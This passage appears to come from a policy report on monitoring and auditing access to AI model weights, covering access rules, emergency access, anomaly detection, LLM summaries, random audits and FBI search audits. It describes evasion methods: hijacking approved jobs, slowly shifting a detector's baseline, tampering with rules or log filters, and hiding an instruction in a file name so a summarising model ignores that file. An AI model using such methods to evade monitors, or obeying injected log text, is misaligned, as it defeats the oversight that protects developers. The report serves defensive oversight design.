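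If the seventh day was typical, up to 270,000 accesses a week remained unexplained. Many were by staff who serve the whole hospital, such as anaesthetists and the nurses who help with intravenous lines. These accesses were hard to explain because the data did not record why each nurse treated a patient. A shared service that converts checkpoints would pose the same problem at an AI developer. *Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection* (2026) looks back on this early research and lists limited context in logs and a lack of validated measures among its main gaps.

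An AI developer can record the reason for each access more easily than a hospital can. Fabbri and LeFevre thought it too burdensome for doctors to type a reason every time they opened a record, but a scheduler can attach a purpose to each job automatically. The developer could then check that purpose against other records. If a job's recorded purpose is to reload weights after a fault, the hardware log should show a fault a few minutes earlier.

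### The accesses that match no rule

Suppose 99.9% of the invented developer's access events match a rule. The remaining 0.1% is 5,000 events a day, or 450,000 a quarter. Reading one day's unmatched events at 30 seconds each would take about 42 hours, which is a day's work for five people and far too much for a board.

Most of those events would have a few causes in common. A program can group them by job, and then group the jobs by the condition they failed and the code they ran. A day's list might look like this:

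| Cause (illustration) | Events | Jobs | Who resolves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New version of an evaluation program, not yet in the register | 3,000 | 24 | Owner of the purpose |
| Register entry that expired overnight | 1,250 | 10 | Owner of the purpose |
| Jobs that moved to a new cluster | 625 | 5 | Cluster manager |
| One job that read Model B and cited no purpose | 125 | 1 | Security investigator |
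| Total | 5,000 | 40 | |

The list has shrunk from 5,000 items to four, and only the last needs an investigator immediately. The first three still need attention, because a thief could hide in a group with a harmless explanation. If 23 of the 24 evaluation jobs sent their results to the usual database and one sent them somewhere else, the shared cause would not show that the odd one was harmless. Reviewers should compare the jobs within each group before closing it.

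It is also better to count jobs than individual access attempts. If the engine refuses a job and the job retries every second, a single mistake will produce 3,600 refusals an hour. A board that saw only that number might take it for an attack.

### Misuse that follows the rules

If an intruder took over a legitimate evaluation job, the intruder's accesses would be among the 4,995,000 events that match the rules, so a match rate of 99.9%, or even 100%, is no evidence against such a takeover.

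Defenders of written rules can reply that narrow rules limit the damage. An intruder with P-017 would get only three checkpoints, and only in cluster 3. Google relies on similar reasoning for its "safe proxies", tools that run a fixed set of commands on an employee's behalf. Someone who misuses an account can run only those commands, and the risky ones need a second person's approval.

This reply is good but incomplete. The intruder in cluster 3 already has the weights in that cluster's memory, and rules about reading files do not determine whether the weights can leave over the network. The developer still needs a way to examine accesses that its rules permit.

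### Rules that go out of date

Rules go out of date as teams merge, clusters move and projects end, unless somebody edits them. Staff in the hospital data changed teams constantly, yet Fabbri and LeFevre found nearly the same common explanations for accesses on different days of the week. All 11 of the shortest templates from the first six days appeared in every period they tested. The data covers only a single week, but it suggests that a developer should write rules about purposes rather than lists of people or teams.

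Software can find some outdated rules. AWS's analysis tool identifies permits that can never apply and permits made redundant by a broader one. The decision log can be used to find rules that no job has used for 90 days. Neither method will find a rule in daily use that has become too generous, for example because a cluster that once held only five evaluation specialists' jobs now holds everyone's. The rule's owner has to notice that, so expiry dates are valuable even though renewals are a nuisance.

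### Emergency access

A system that denies access by default will sometimes block legitimate access when it is most needed. If an error in the rules stopped every serving job from loading its model, engineers would need a way to bypass the rules. They call this "breakglass" access, after fire alarms that people activate by breaking a pane of glass.

Google grants employees emergency privileges, which require a reason and a second person's approval and usually last less than a day. For the most sensitive services, the request must refer to an emergency in progress. One person can act alone only if the normal controls have locked everybody out. Google keeps the keys for that case offline in tamper-resistant hardware and records the whole session.

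Google also reviews breakglass use afterwards. *Design for Least Privilege* (Barrett, Joyner and colleagues) describes engineering teams that go through the past week's cases together. Teammates can spot well-disguised abuse because they know what the work normally requires. A central team looks for outside intruders, who may do only one or two odd things in each team's systems. If the same emergency recurs, the usual remedy is to build a safer, routine way to do the task.

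Barrett and colleagues warn that without a culture of careful review, audits can become rubber stamps and breakglass access can become routine. They address this partly by requiring reasons for access that software can check. When a support employee at Google opens a customer's payment details and cites a case number, a program can confirm that the case belongs to that customer. An engineer at an AI developer could likewise cite an incident number, and a program could confirm that the incident was open and involved the model being accessed.

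Checking accesses against written rules cannot reconstruct what an engineer did in an open-ended session. A log may reliably record only that someone opened a command line on a machine with the weights, because a knowledgeable insider can evade many recording tools. A developer could avoid many of these sessions by preparing narrow emergency commands in advance, such as one that restores the previous version of the rules.

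The board's workload depends on the number of exceptions. If there were one a week, directors could read a paragraph on each of the 13 in a quarter. If there were ten a day, the quarter's total would be 900, and somebody would have to summarise them. Standing exemptions need separate scrutiny because they never appear as emergencies. For example, Google exempts some experiments from its code checks, though these involve no sensitive data.

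### Control over the rules

Like the purpose register, the rules need protection from anyone who could edit them to authorise a theft. A dishonest administrator could also add a job to a privileged group, which changes what the job can do without changing a rule. They could disable a rule by switching it to "dryrun", or hide the evidence with a filter on the decision log. Restricting access to the rule files alone would not prevent any of these.

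Meta limits who may create a data label, attach it to a dataset or remove it. An AI developer could similarly limit who may change its rules, groups, enforcement settings and log filters, and require a second person to approve each change. It could also have a separate team control its most important prohibitions, since in Cedar no permit can override a prohibition. Someone with full control of the machine running the engine could still replace the engine, unless that machine ran only signed code.

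Automated comparison would help the second person. Suppose an engineer edits the rule for P-017 so that it also accepts cluster 9, and describes the edit as routine maintenance. The comparison would classify the new rules as more permissive, and the solver could give an example of a request that only the new rules allow. The developer could send every such change to an approver outside the engineer's team and let changes that only tighten access go through the ordinary process. The approver would still have to find out what cluster 9 is and who can log in to it.

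## Summarising unusual access for human reviewers

An intruder who takes over an approved evaluation job can obey every written rule and still behave oddly. Suppose the job normally reads Model A's final checkpoint once, writes a small file of scores and stops. Under the intruder's control, it reads the checkpoint twice and runs for six hours longer than usual. No rule forbids a second read, because legitimate jobs sometimes need one after a fault. Software with a record of the job's usual pattern could still flag the run for an investigator to look into.

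The best argument for anomaly detection is that it can catch misuse by a permitted identity. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, expected it to catch abuses of legitimate privileges that are hard to write into a policy, as well as new kinds of attack. In tests that Axelsson reviewed, detectors that search for known attack patterns had sharply lower detection rates when the attacks were unfamiliar. Directors would also find a short account of unusual cases easier to read than a set of rules.

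### From a baseline to a written summary

At the invented developer, the process could work as follows:

1. Software builds a baseline, a record of what is usual. It covers how much of a model each job reads, which checkpoints, at what hours, from which machines, and what the job writes afterwards.
2. The software scores each new job by how far it departs from its own baseline and from its peers, such as other evaluations of models of a similar size.
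3. It groups related alarms into cases, so that one cluster move produces a single case.
4. An investigator, perhaps helped by a language model, writes up each case. The head of weight security receives a weekly summary of the cases, and the board receives a quarterly summary of the weekly ones.

A separate baseline for each combination of program and purpose would be more precise than one for each service identity, which would mix too many unrelated jobs. This is another reason to record the purpose of every job.

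Alghamdi, Layeghy and Portmann (2026), in *LLMs for Zero-Shot Threat Detection via Structured Risk Indicators*, used language models for the scoring. Their system sorts each user's log entries by time and splits them into short overlapping windows, of ten entries each in one dataset. It can retrieve the three most similar windows from the user's previous 500. One model rates the new window from 0 to 1 on 17 indicators, such as the volume of files read and activity outside normal hours. A second model reads the ratings in sequence, because misuse tends to appear as a burst of odd activity and a single window may look harmless.

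Some warning signs don't require a learned baseline. In *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose watching for privileged access to model files, unauthorised writes to them, and changes to the store of approved models made by anything other than the authorised service account. Theirs is a position paper and does not measure how well these signals work.

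### Which jobs have a usual pattern

A baseline of normal access should be easier to set for training jobs than for people, whose access patterns can change when they take holidays or move departments. The Meta system described earlier, for example, saves a checkpoint roughly every half hour. A developer can also calculate some of the baseline instead of learning it from past access. If a job on 1,000 GPUs restarts and each GPU loads one file, the log should contain about 1,000 reads, and 2,000 would need an explanation.

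Serving jobs are regular too, but their reads rise and fall with customer demand and the developer's settings. In the Ant Group simulation, halving the time an idle model stayed on its GPUs nearly doubled reloads. A detector without information about the new setting would have flagged almost every machine. Feeding configuration changes into the detector would prevent many such alarms. No AI developer is known to have published a test of any of this on its weight logs, so the advantage over people is plausible but unmeasured.

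Theft is much harder to detect in research jobs than in serving jobs, because researchers try things that nobody has done before. A new experiment has no history to compare against, and it may legitimately read an old checkpoint at 3 a.m., restart ten times and save unfamiliar kinds of files. AI agents add to the difficulty because their behaviour varies with the task. Thieves therefore have good reason to steal a research identity. The developer should report its results for research jobs separately, because good figures for serving jobs could otherwise hide poor detection in research jobs, where it matters more.

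Axelsson warned that an attacker might also change the baseline by teaching a detector that illegitimate activity is normal. If a compromised job read 5% more each week, it would be reading twice as much after 15 weeks, and no single week would stand out. Comparing each job with its behaviour six months earlier would expose slow growth, as would a fixed limit in the purpose register.

### Why almost every alarm is false

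Misuse of weights is presumably very rare, and this makes even an accurate detector hard to use. Axelsson set out the calculation with Bayes' theorem, a standard rule of probability:

```
chance that an alarm is real  =        b × d
                                 ---------------------
                                 b × d  +  (1 − b) × f

b = share of events that are misuse (the base rate)
d = share of misuse that the detector flags
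f = share of harmless events that it flags (the false alarm rate)
```

Suppose that one of the invented developer's 450 million access events in a quarter is misuse, and that the detector always flags misuse but also wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 harmless events. It will raise about 45,000 false alarms and one true one, so any given alarm has about a 0.002% chance of being real.

That is 500 alarms a day. If each took half an hour to investigate, the developer would need 31 people working eight hours a day. In a quarter, they would see one real case and probably not recognise it. For half the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to 1 in 450 million.

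Most people overlook the base rate when they judge a detector, which is the fallacy in Axelsson's title. His example was a small computer site with a million log records and two intrusions a day. Each intrusion affected ten records, so he treated ten records as one event, which left 100,000 events a day. For two-thirds of its alarms to be real, a detector that caught every intrusion could wrongly flag only about 1 event in 100,000, or one a day. At 100 false alarms a day, only about 2% of alarms would be real. The false alarm rate mattered far more than the share of intrusions caught. With one false alarm a day, a detector that caught only 70% of intrusions would still have real alarms 58% of the time, compared with 66% for one that caught them all.

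Every anomaly detector in the studies Axelsson compared had a false alarm rate at least ten times too high. Those results are 25 years old, but the same arithmetic applies today, and logs have grown since then.

Too many false alarms can also make people stop trusting the alarm system. Axelsson found no experiments on this in computer security, so he turned to studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills. He concluded that most operators would have lost all faith in a system by the time half its alarms were false. He also recalled old advice that burglars should strike during normal working hours, when guards are used to false alarms and may be lax.

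Investigators could wait for more evidence before they respond. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyses such policies because acting on every alarm is expensive and ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. Waiting is risky with model weights because moving a trillion-parameter model between machines inside a data centre can take less than a minute, although sending it out over the internet would probably take longer.

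### Grouping alarms and combining signals

The calculation above treats misuse as a single event, but copying a whole model would normally take many reads. A detector that scores whole jobs can consider all of a job's reads together, and it has far fewer items to judge. The invented developer runs 3.6 million jobs a quarter. If one of those jobs is bad and the detector wrongly flags 1 harmless job in 10,000, it will raise 360 false alarms a quarter, or four a day, which one or two investigators could handle.

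Grouping the old alarms by job would not guarantee this improvement. If the 45,000 false alarms fell at random among the events, they would be spread over about 44,700 different jobs, so grouping would barely reduce the number of cases to review. If instead each unusual job set off alarms on all of its 125 events, the alarms would form only 360 cases. The saving depends on how the alarms cluster, which the developer would have to measure.

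Combining signals can further reduce the number of cases. Suppose one signal is an unusual volume of reads and another is an unusual destination for a job's output. Each wrongly flags 1 harmless job in 1,000, and the developer opens a case only when both appear.

| Method (illustration, one bad job, always flagged) | False alarms per quarter | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| Score each event | 45,000 | 1 in 45,000 |
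| Score each job | 360 | 1 in 361 |
| Two independent signals per job | 3 or 4 | About 1 in 5 |
| Two signals that often occur together | 360 | 1 in 361 |

The third row assumes that the signals are independent, and real signals often aren't. Moving a job to a new cluster could change its destination and make it reload its weights several times. If one in ten jobs that wrongly set off the first signal also set off the second, the false alarms would return to 360.

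Requiring two signals also makes it easier to miss misuse. If each signal independently caught 90% of bad jobs, requiring both would catch 81%. *OrgForge-IT* (Flynt, 2026) simulates a company to test detectors. One invented employee put a secret credential in a description of a code change and did nothing else suspicious. A rule that required two signals could never catch him, so Flynt added a separate scan for single events that are serious in themselves. Another employee copied files, compressed them and moved the archive out on successive days. A detector that looked at one period at a time might not connect the three steps.

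For weights, the equivalent of Flynt's separate scan would be a short list of events that always open a case. The list should include writing a complete model to an unknown destination, even if the job otherwise looks normal.

### How well language models find misuse in logs

Language models might reduce false alarms by considering context that a simple score ignores. Recent experiments give mixed results, and their test data contain far more misuse than a real log of weight accesses would.

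Alghamdi and colleagues tested their system on records of a simulated organisation with 2,000 employees, 99 of whom misbehaved. It caught 94% of the malicious windows, and 49% of the windows it flagged were malicious. But 46% of all windows in the test were malicious, so flagging every window would have scored almost as well. The figures imply that the system flagged about 86% of the harmless windows. The test was hard because the harmless windows came from just before or after an attack by the same person. The models were also small, with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters, and current models are much more capable.

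On a second dataset of network records, grouping entries by user instead of by pair of connected machines raised the share of alarms that were correct from 20% to 36%. But about 36% of the user-grouped windows were malicious, so the system did no better than chance, and the increase is weaker support for grouping by user than it appears.

Language models also require too much computation to examine every window. The 99 misbehaving employees alone produced 3.4 million windows, from which Alghamdi and colleagues selected 9,571 using labels that showed where the attacks were. A developer looking for an unknown theft would have no such labels and would need a detector that uses less computation to choose what the language model examines.

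Flynt's results show that the number of false alarms depends heavily on the choice of model. Ten models examined 51 days of simulated activity. Before any misconduct began, most wrongly flagged one of the 48 innocent employees, but one model flagged 39. If the invented developer's 400 service identities produced false alarms at the same rates, most models would wrongly flag about eight and the worst would flag about 325.

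Flynt also tested whether the models could tell a culprit from a victim. In the simulation, an attacker telephoned an employee called Chris, and an unfamiliar device logged in to Chris's account 17 minutes later. All ten models linked the call to the login, but eight still treated Chris as a suspect, although his own phone was also in normal use that day. Only Claude Opus 4.6 and Devstral 2 cleared him. At an AI developer, a summary with a similar mistake would blame the evaluation team for reads by someone who had stolen the credential for the team's job.

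Models did better when they investigated a specific alert. In *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (2026), they ran prepared searches of the logs, wrote further searches and gave a verdict. They averaged 93% accuracy on malicious cases and called harmless cases malicious in fewer than 1% of runs. Some models often answered that they were uncertain, which left the case for a person. If that error rate held for the invented developer's 360 false alarms, the models would call fewer than four of them malicious. But the experiment used simple attacks, such as repeated password guessing, and a thief using a valid credential would be harder to recognise.

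Even deliberately unbalanced test data make a detector look better than it would in practice. *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection* (2025) made 1% of its log entries threats, to imitate their rarity. At that rate, the detector that gave the invented developer 45,000 false alarms would be right 99% of the time. A developer should therefore ask a vendor for the false alarm rate on harmless activity and multiply it by its own number of jobs.

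### What AI developers monitor now

OpenAI has described the most detailed current system, but it monitors what models do, not who reads their weights. According to OpenAI's August 2026 announcement, small detectors first inspect a model's internal activity at every token, the short unit of text that a model produces. They pass possible problems to automated investigators that use progressively more computing power. The investigators examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events for signs of unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour or attempts to defeat safeguards.

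OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting something concerning. If a critical security boundary has probably been crossed, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. These teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This rule handles uncertainty sensibly, because an unresolved alarm stops the work instead of waiting in a queue. False alarms can also interrupt legitimate work, so OpenAI has a strong reason to keep them rare. Someone still has to act on an alert, however quickly it arrives, and OpenAI missed warnings in 2026, as a later section describes.

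The system covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools for models at least as capable as one called Sol. For the more capable Astra, it covers every use with tools. OpenAI estimates that the system uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models it monitors. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* pointed out that OpenAI did not say what share of its total computing power this is. Reviewing weight logs should take much less computing power, because a log entry is short and a detector needs to score only 40,000 jobs a day at the invented developer. The August announcement mentions logs only to say that OpenAI is improving its ability to collect and monitor security logs. A separate OpenAI statement about Astra mentions stronger protection and encryption of weights, and additional monitoring and detection.

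An earlier OpenAI monitor for internal coding agents provides a rare count of alarms from real use. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that the monitor covered tens of millions of coding sessions in five months. About 1,000 conversations set off alerts of moderate severity, many of them deliberate tests, and no real conversation reached the highest level. That is at most one alert per 10,000 sessions, or four a day if the same rate applied to the invented developer's jobs. According to OpenAI, the monitor also flagged every interaction that employees reported separately. But employees and the monitor could have missed the same things, so planted tests would give a better estimate of what it misses.

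Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has a plan that comes closer to reviewing access. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets a goal of establishing "comprehensive, centralized records of all our critical AI development activities" and using AI to analyze them for problems such as "concerning behavior by insiders (both human and AI) and security threats". The target date is 1 January 2027, and the goal was still open in the list dated 19 October 2026.

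Anthropic gives preventing model theft as one reason for the goal, so the records would probably include access to weights, but the goal does not mention weight logs. It also does not commit Anthropic to reporting the results to its board. The directors do receive the unredacted roadmap, so they can see what the company plans to monitor.

Anthropic's *Previous goals* describes an AI review that checked a sample of the company's training data against the principles it sets for Claude. The review found nothing that existing reviews were not already catching, so Anthropic stopped running it routinely. Directors could face the same decision about a detector that reports no misuse of weights for a year. They could not tell from its reports alone whether there was no misuse or the detector was unable to find it.

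### What a summary can hide

An account loses details each time someone shortens it. In this example from the fictional developer, each writer had only the previous version, and no sentence is plainly false when compared with that version.

| Reader | What the reader receives (illustration) |
|---|---|
| Investigator | Job 18920 read Model A's final checkpoint twice. Its owner thinks it retried after a hardware fault. The hardware log for that hour is missing. |
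| Head of weight security | Job 18920 read a checkpoint twice, attributed to a retry after a hardware fault. |
| Board | Investigators reviewed 360 cases of unusual access and found an explanation for each. |

The most important fact in the case is that the hardware log is missing, since an intruder might have deleted it. The summary no longer mentioned this after one round of editing, and the version that reached the board presented an owner's guess as the explanation.

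Language models have a similar weakness. *SLS-Bench* (Iakovlev, Spanring and Flechl, 2026) tested 14 models on summarising computer failures from simulated logs that averaged 56,000 entries. The best models reconstructed the overall story well, but were weaker at describing how the failure developed and at supporting their claims with evidence, which are the parts an investigator would need to check. The task was also easier than reviewing weight access. The invented developer's daily log is about 90 times as long, and most days of weight access should contain no misuse, whereas every log in the test contained a failure.

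*OmitEHR* (Lin, 2026) reports that evaluations of AI-written summaries of patients' records now find omissions to be the most common failure. Lin's software learned from past summaries which sentences clinicians tend to include, then listed important sentences that an AI-written summary had left out. Two doctors reviewed the results for 25 hospital admissions and found an average of 5.6 clinically meaningful omissions per summary, counting any that at least one of them confirmed. The check took less than 20 seconds and cost at most 13 cents. An AI developer could afford that for every case, but it would lack the many past examples from which the software learned. It could start with a fixed list of facts that no summary may leave out, such as missing logs and explanations that rest on one person's word.

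Someone could also manipulate the summary, because log entries contain text that a job's user may have chosen, such as file names. Zhang and colleagues warn of instructions hidden in outside material, and a thief could put an instruction in a file's name for the language model to ignore that file. The developer should have ordinary software count and group the events before a language model processes any text, so that the model can affect how a case is worded but not whether it exists.

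*LLM4Log* (2026), a review of research on language models and logs, likewise favours selecting and grouping the evidence before a model writes anything. According to the review, a log summary is useful only if it stays faithful to concrete evidence. To let readers check this, each statement to the board should link to its cases, each case to its jobs, and each job to its access events. In the example, a director or an auditor who followed the link for job 18920 would find the note about the missing log. A program could check every link to confirm that the events exist and that the numbers agree.

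Links help a reader check the cases in the summary, but to notice a missing case, the reader also needs totals that add up. The report from the invented developer could state that the developer ran 3.6 million jobs, how many of them the detector scored, and how the 360 cases ended: 310 explained by another record, 47 explained only by the job's owner and 3 unexplained. The board could then ask about the 47 cases. The report should also disclose any change to the detector's threshold, because raising it would reduce the number of cases without making the weights safer.

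Directors could follow five of the 360 links, but would not have time to follow them all. They or an independent auditor should choose the five, because a manager could avoid the awkward ones.

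## Auditing a sample of jobs in depth

The 360 cases in the hypothetical developer's quarterly summary all come from jobs that its detector flagged. A hijacked job that looked normal would be among the other 3.6 million or so, which nobody would examine. An auditor can cover those jobs too by drawing a random sample from the complete list and investigating each job in the sample in depth.

If the auditor is equally likely to pick any job, the share of picked jobs that broke the rules is a fair estimate of the share among all jobs, and the auditor can calculate its likely error. A board can't get this estimate from written rules or anomaly detection, because rules can't check whether a job's stated purpose is true and alarms don't show what the detector missed. The auditor can also pick jobs at random without any theory of what misuse looks like. The margin of error depends almost entirely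 on how many jobs the auditor examines, so a sample large enough for 40,000 jobs is also large enough for 3.6 million.

The argument requires an auditor who did not run, own or approve the jobs. (Who should employ the auditor is a separate question, which a later section takes up.)

### Tracing one job

Suppose the auditor draws job 20416 from the invented developer's list.

| Step | Evidence | Result (illustration) |
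|---|---|---|
| Access events | Storage log entries with this job number | 125 reads of Model A's final checkpoint, no writes |
| Job | Scheduler's record and signed credential | Ran for three hours in cluster 3, citing entry P-017 |
| Code | Program's fingerprint, source code and settings | Evaluation program 4.2, with an optional recording feature switched on |
| Approval | The version of P-017 in force that day | In force; the head of weight security had approved it |
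| Owner | The head of evaluations' explanation, and older records that could contradict it | A test plan from the previous month lists the run |
| Output | Everything the job wrote, sent or passed to another job | Scores in the results database, and a 40-gigabyte recording of the model's internal activity in a shared folder |

The job passed every rule in the policy engine, because the engine checks requests to the weight store and the recording went somewhere else. But P-017 covers only scores, so the auditor would report a violation. The violation is probably harmless, since an engineer may have wanted the recording to investigate a strange result. The auditor would still search for other jobs that used the same setting and ask who can open the shared folder.

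A program could carry out the first four steps for every job, which would leave the auditor more time for the last two, where judgement is needed. The auditor has to decide whether to believe the owner's explanation, which is more credible if a record from before the audit supports it, and has to notice, for example, that a 40-gigabyte file is too large to be a table of scores.

### Checking that the list is complete

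An auditor can't pick a job that is missing from the list. Before drawing a sample, the auditor should therefore compare the storage system's count of reads and writes with the number of loads and saves recorded in the jobs' own logs.

| Source | Count for one day (illustration) |
|---|---|
| Storage log | 5,000,000 |
| Jobs' own logs, added together | 4,998,750 |
| Difference | 1,250 |

An average job causes 125 events, so the difference equals the events from ten average jobs. Ten jobs may have crashed before they saved their logs, or a program that was not on the scheduler's list may have read the weights. The auditor has to match the counts job by job to find out, because in the totals, one job's missing entries can cancel out another's duplicates.

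Conversely, if a job's log includes reads that are missing from the storage log, the storage system may have dropped entries, or the job may have fetched the weights from another machine's memory. To check those transfers, the auditor would need a third count, for example from the network equipment. Comparing the scheduler's list of jobs with the GPUs in use would help find programs that kept no log at all.

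The comparison is less reliable if the same person can alter both counts. A thief who controls one job can falsify that job's log, but would also have to alter the storage log to make the counts match. An administrator who can edit both logs could do so.

### How many jobs to audit

Let p be the share of jobs that violate the rules. A randomly chosen job is clean with probability 1 − p, and if the auditor picks n jobs from a very long list, all of them are clean with probability (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. For a 95% chance of meeting at least one violation, the chance of meeting none must be 5%:

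```
(1 − p)^n        =  0.05
n × ln(1 − p)    =  ln(0.05)
n                =  ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

ln = natural logarithm
```

The next table rounds n up to a whole job. It also assumes that a deep audit takes four hours and that an auditor works 500 hours a quarter.

| Share of jobs that violate the rules | Bad jobs among 3.6 million | Jobs to audit | Auditors needed (illustration) |
|---|---|---|---|
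| 1% | 36,000 | 299 | 2 or 3 |
| 0.1% | 3,600 | 2,995 | 24 |
| 0.01% | 360 | 29,956 | 240 |

A tenfold rarer violation needs roughly a tenfold larger sample. The invented developer could easily afford the first row and might afford the second.

If all 299 jobs are clean, the auditor can tell the board with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of all jobs broke the rules. Directors could easily take this to mean there were no violations, when there could have been more than 30,000. The auditor should therefore give the limit as a number of jobs as well as a percentage.

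If a sample does contain violations, the board can estimate a range for the violation rate. Three violations in 2,995 jobs suggest a rate of 0.1%, but the 95% range runs from about 0.02% to 0.29%, or from roughly 700 to 10,500 jobs in the quarter. Although that range is wide, directors could still judge whether the problem is small or large and see from quarter to quarter whether it is shrinking.

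### One bad job among millions

Random sampling is almost useless against the board's worst case, a single theft. If one job among 3.6 million is bad, a random sample of 2,995 has about a 1 in 1,200 chance of including it. To have a 95% chance, the auditor would need to examine 95% of all jobs, or 3.42 million. A better formula would not improve these odds, because a random draw uses no information about which job is bad.

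Sampling is much better at finding habits. If an engineer misused ten jobs a day, there would be 900 bad jobs in a quarter, and the same sample would have a 53% chance of including at least one. After two quarters the chance would be 78%. Shared credentials, false purposes and forgotten copies are mostly habits, and they make a theft easier to commit and harder to notice. An auditor who finds and ends them reduces the risk of theft, even if the sample never includes a job used for theft.

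### Drawing the sample

The auditor should sample jobs rather than access events. When a training job restarts on 16,384 GPUs and each GPU reads one file, the job creates 16,384 events. An event picked at random would be 16,384 times as likely to come from that restart as from a job that read a single file. An auditor who sampled events would therefore spend most of the quarter looking at restarts.

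Some jobs deserve more attention than others, such as those that copied weights, ran under an emergency override or used a research identity. Suppose 36,000 of the invented developer's jobs, or 1%, fall into this high-risk group, and the auditor draws 2,000 of the 2,995 jobs in its sample from them. If the one bad job is in that group, the chance of finding it rises from 0.08% to 5.6%. If it is among the ordinary jobs, the chance falls to 0.03%. If a group is small enough, such as the few hundred jobs that wrote a complete model to a new destination, the auditor can examine every job in it.

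Weighting the sample by risk complicates the board's estimate of the overall violation rate. If the auditor found 20 violations among the 2,000 high-risk jobs and none among the 995 others, dividing 20 by 2,995 would give a misleading rate of 0.67%. The high-risk group has a rate of 1% but makes up only 1% of all jobs, so the best overall estimate is 0.01%. That estimate is uncertain, because the rate among the other 99% of jobs could be as high as 0.3% even if the auditor found no violations in a sample of 995.

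The auditor should draw the sample only after the developer has sealed the log by giving the auditor the log's latest cryptographic fingerprint. If managers knew the sample in advance, they could make sure those jobs were in order. If they could still edit the log after the draw, they could tidy up the records for the chosen jobs. The draw should use random numbers that nobody could have predicted when the log was sealed. The developer also has to keep the code, settings, register entries and outputs for every job until the audit ends, because any job could be in the sample.

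### Planted tests

A clean audit may mean that no misuse occurred, or that the auditor failed to recognise it. Planted tests help tell these apart. The developer runs a harmless imitation of misuse and checks whether anyone notices, and how quickly. For example, a job with a valid credential could cite P-017 and copy a file that has the name and size of Model A's final checkpoint but contains only random numbers.

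Such a job tests the policy engine, the detector and the investigators. It would rarely test the auditors, because a random sample of 2,995 jobs would almost certainly miss it. To test whether auditors recognise misuse, someone has to add planted jobs to the sample after it is drawn, without telling the auditors which ones they are. Reports to the board should not count planted jobs as violations.

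The sample-size formula also gives the number of tests needed, if p stands for the share of tests that investigators miss. If they notice all 20 out of 20, the board can be 95% confident that they would notice at least 86% of similar misuse. Raising the 86% to 95% takes 59 successes in a row. Testing costs far less than waiting for real thefts, and it gives directors evidence of how much misuse investigators would notice, which a year without alarms can't provide.

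The tests cover only kinds of misuse that the planner has thought of, and investigators may learn to recognise the planner's style. A test can also cause real disruption if a security team responds by shutting down a cluster. At least one person with the authority to stop the response should know about each test in advance.

### The FBI's audits of surveillance searches

The FBI has audited the purposes behind samples of its searches and published enough about the results to show how such audits work and fail. Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act let agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad, which include messages to and from Americans. Congress let the law lapse in June 2026, but collection continues under a court certification from March, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

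FBI staff may search this data for terms such as an American's name. Each search must have an authorised purpose, usually to find foreign intelligence. It must also rest on specific facts and be narrow enough to avoid retrieving unnecessary material. These conditions resemble those in a purpose register. The Department of Justice (DOJ) oversees the FBI, and its Office of the Inspector General gives the fullest account of how the FBI checks these conditions in *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025).

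At first, the FBI did not require staff to write down why they had searched for an American. The court that supervises the programme objected in 2018, partly because this made the searches hard to oversee. The FBI then let staff choose from a list of ready-made reasons, but the court doubted that choosing one amounted to a statement of facts. Since late 2021, staff have had to explain each such search in their own words. An AI developer should expect the same doubt if its engineers pick a purpose from a list.

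The FBI set up an internal audit office in 2020, and its auditors now use a checklist similar to the deep audit described above. They check whether the right person approved a search, whether its terms match the approved ones, and whether the stated facts justify it. If something is missing, they email the person who ran the search.

| Period | Searches reviewed | Share that complied |
|---|---|---|
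| April 2020 to March 2021 | Sample of 2,159 | 82% |
| July 2021 to March 2022 | Sample of 558 | 96% |
| April 2024 to April 2025 | All 9,089 that staff had labelled as concerning Americans | 98.6% |

The first two rows also include searches of data from other foreign-intelligence surveillance. The third row comes from lawyers in the DOJ's National Security Division, after a 2024 law required a review of every such search.

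If the auditors chose the first two samples at random, each figure has a margin of error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the rise from 82% to 96% is too large to be due to chance. Between the two audits, the FBI stopped including Section 702 data in searches by default and began requiring a lawyer's approval for large batches. But according to the DOJ's lawyers, the auditors had also become better at applying the legal standard, so the two figures may not measure quite the same thing.

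The lawyers could review every labelled search in the third period only because there were so few. The FBI ran almost 3 million searches for Americans in the year to November 2021, but 5,518, not counting repeats, in the year to November 2024. Of the 127 violations in the third period, 37 involved typing errors, and only 18 lacked a sufficient factual basis. *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), an official summary, reports 98.9% compliance since the 2024 law.

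The lawyers also drew a random sample of 498 searches that staff had labelled as *not* concerning Americans. Four broke the rules, including two that did concern Americans and had escaped the full review because they were mislabelled. An AI developer that examined every high-risk job would also miss mislabelled ones if engineers assigned the risk labels, but it could check the labels with little effort by reviewing a small random sample of the remaining jobs. Errors were also concentrated among certain people. Across several reviews, the lawyers found 66 searches mislabelled in this way, and one person who had relied on outdated guidance was responsible for 37. An auditor who finds one violation should therefore look at everything else the same person ran.

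The most damaging criticism is that the audits drew their samples from incomplete records. In about August 2024, the lawyers learned of a filter in the FBI's main search system that let staff pick out one person's communications from a list. They concluded that each use of the filter was a separate search. The system had never recorded these uses, so no auditor could have sampled them. The lawyers thought most would have met the legal standard, because each narrowed an earlier search, but they had no records to check.

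The Brennan Center, an advocacy group, argued that the rise in compliance "cannot be taken at face value" for this reason. It also cited press reports that the FBI, the National Security Agency and the CIA had kept using similar tools. The court objected to such tools in a ruling of 17 March 2026, according to a New York Times report recounted in The American Prospect (2026). Laperruque (2026) complained in *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* that the government was still withholding the ruling in late October. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many searches the 98.9% figure leaves out.

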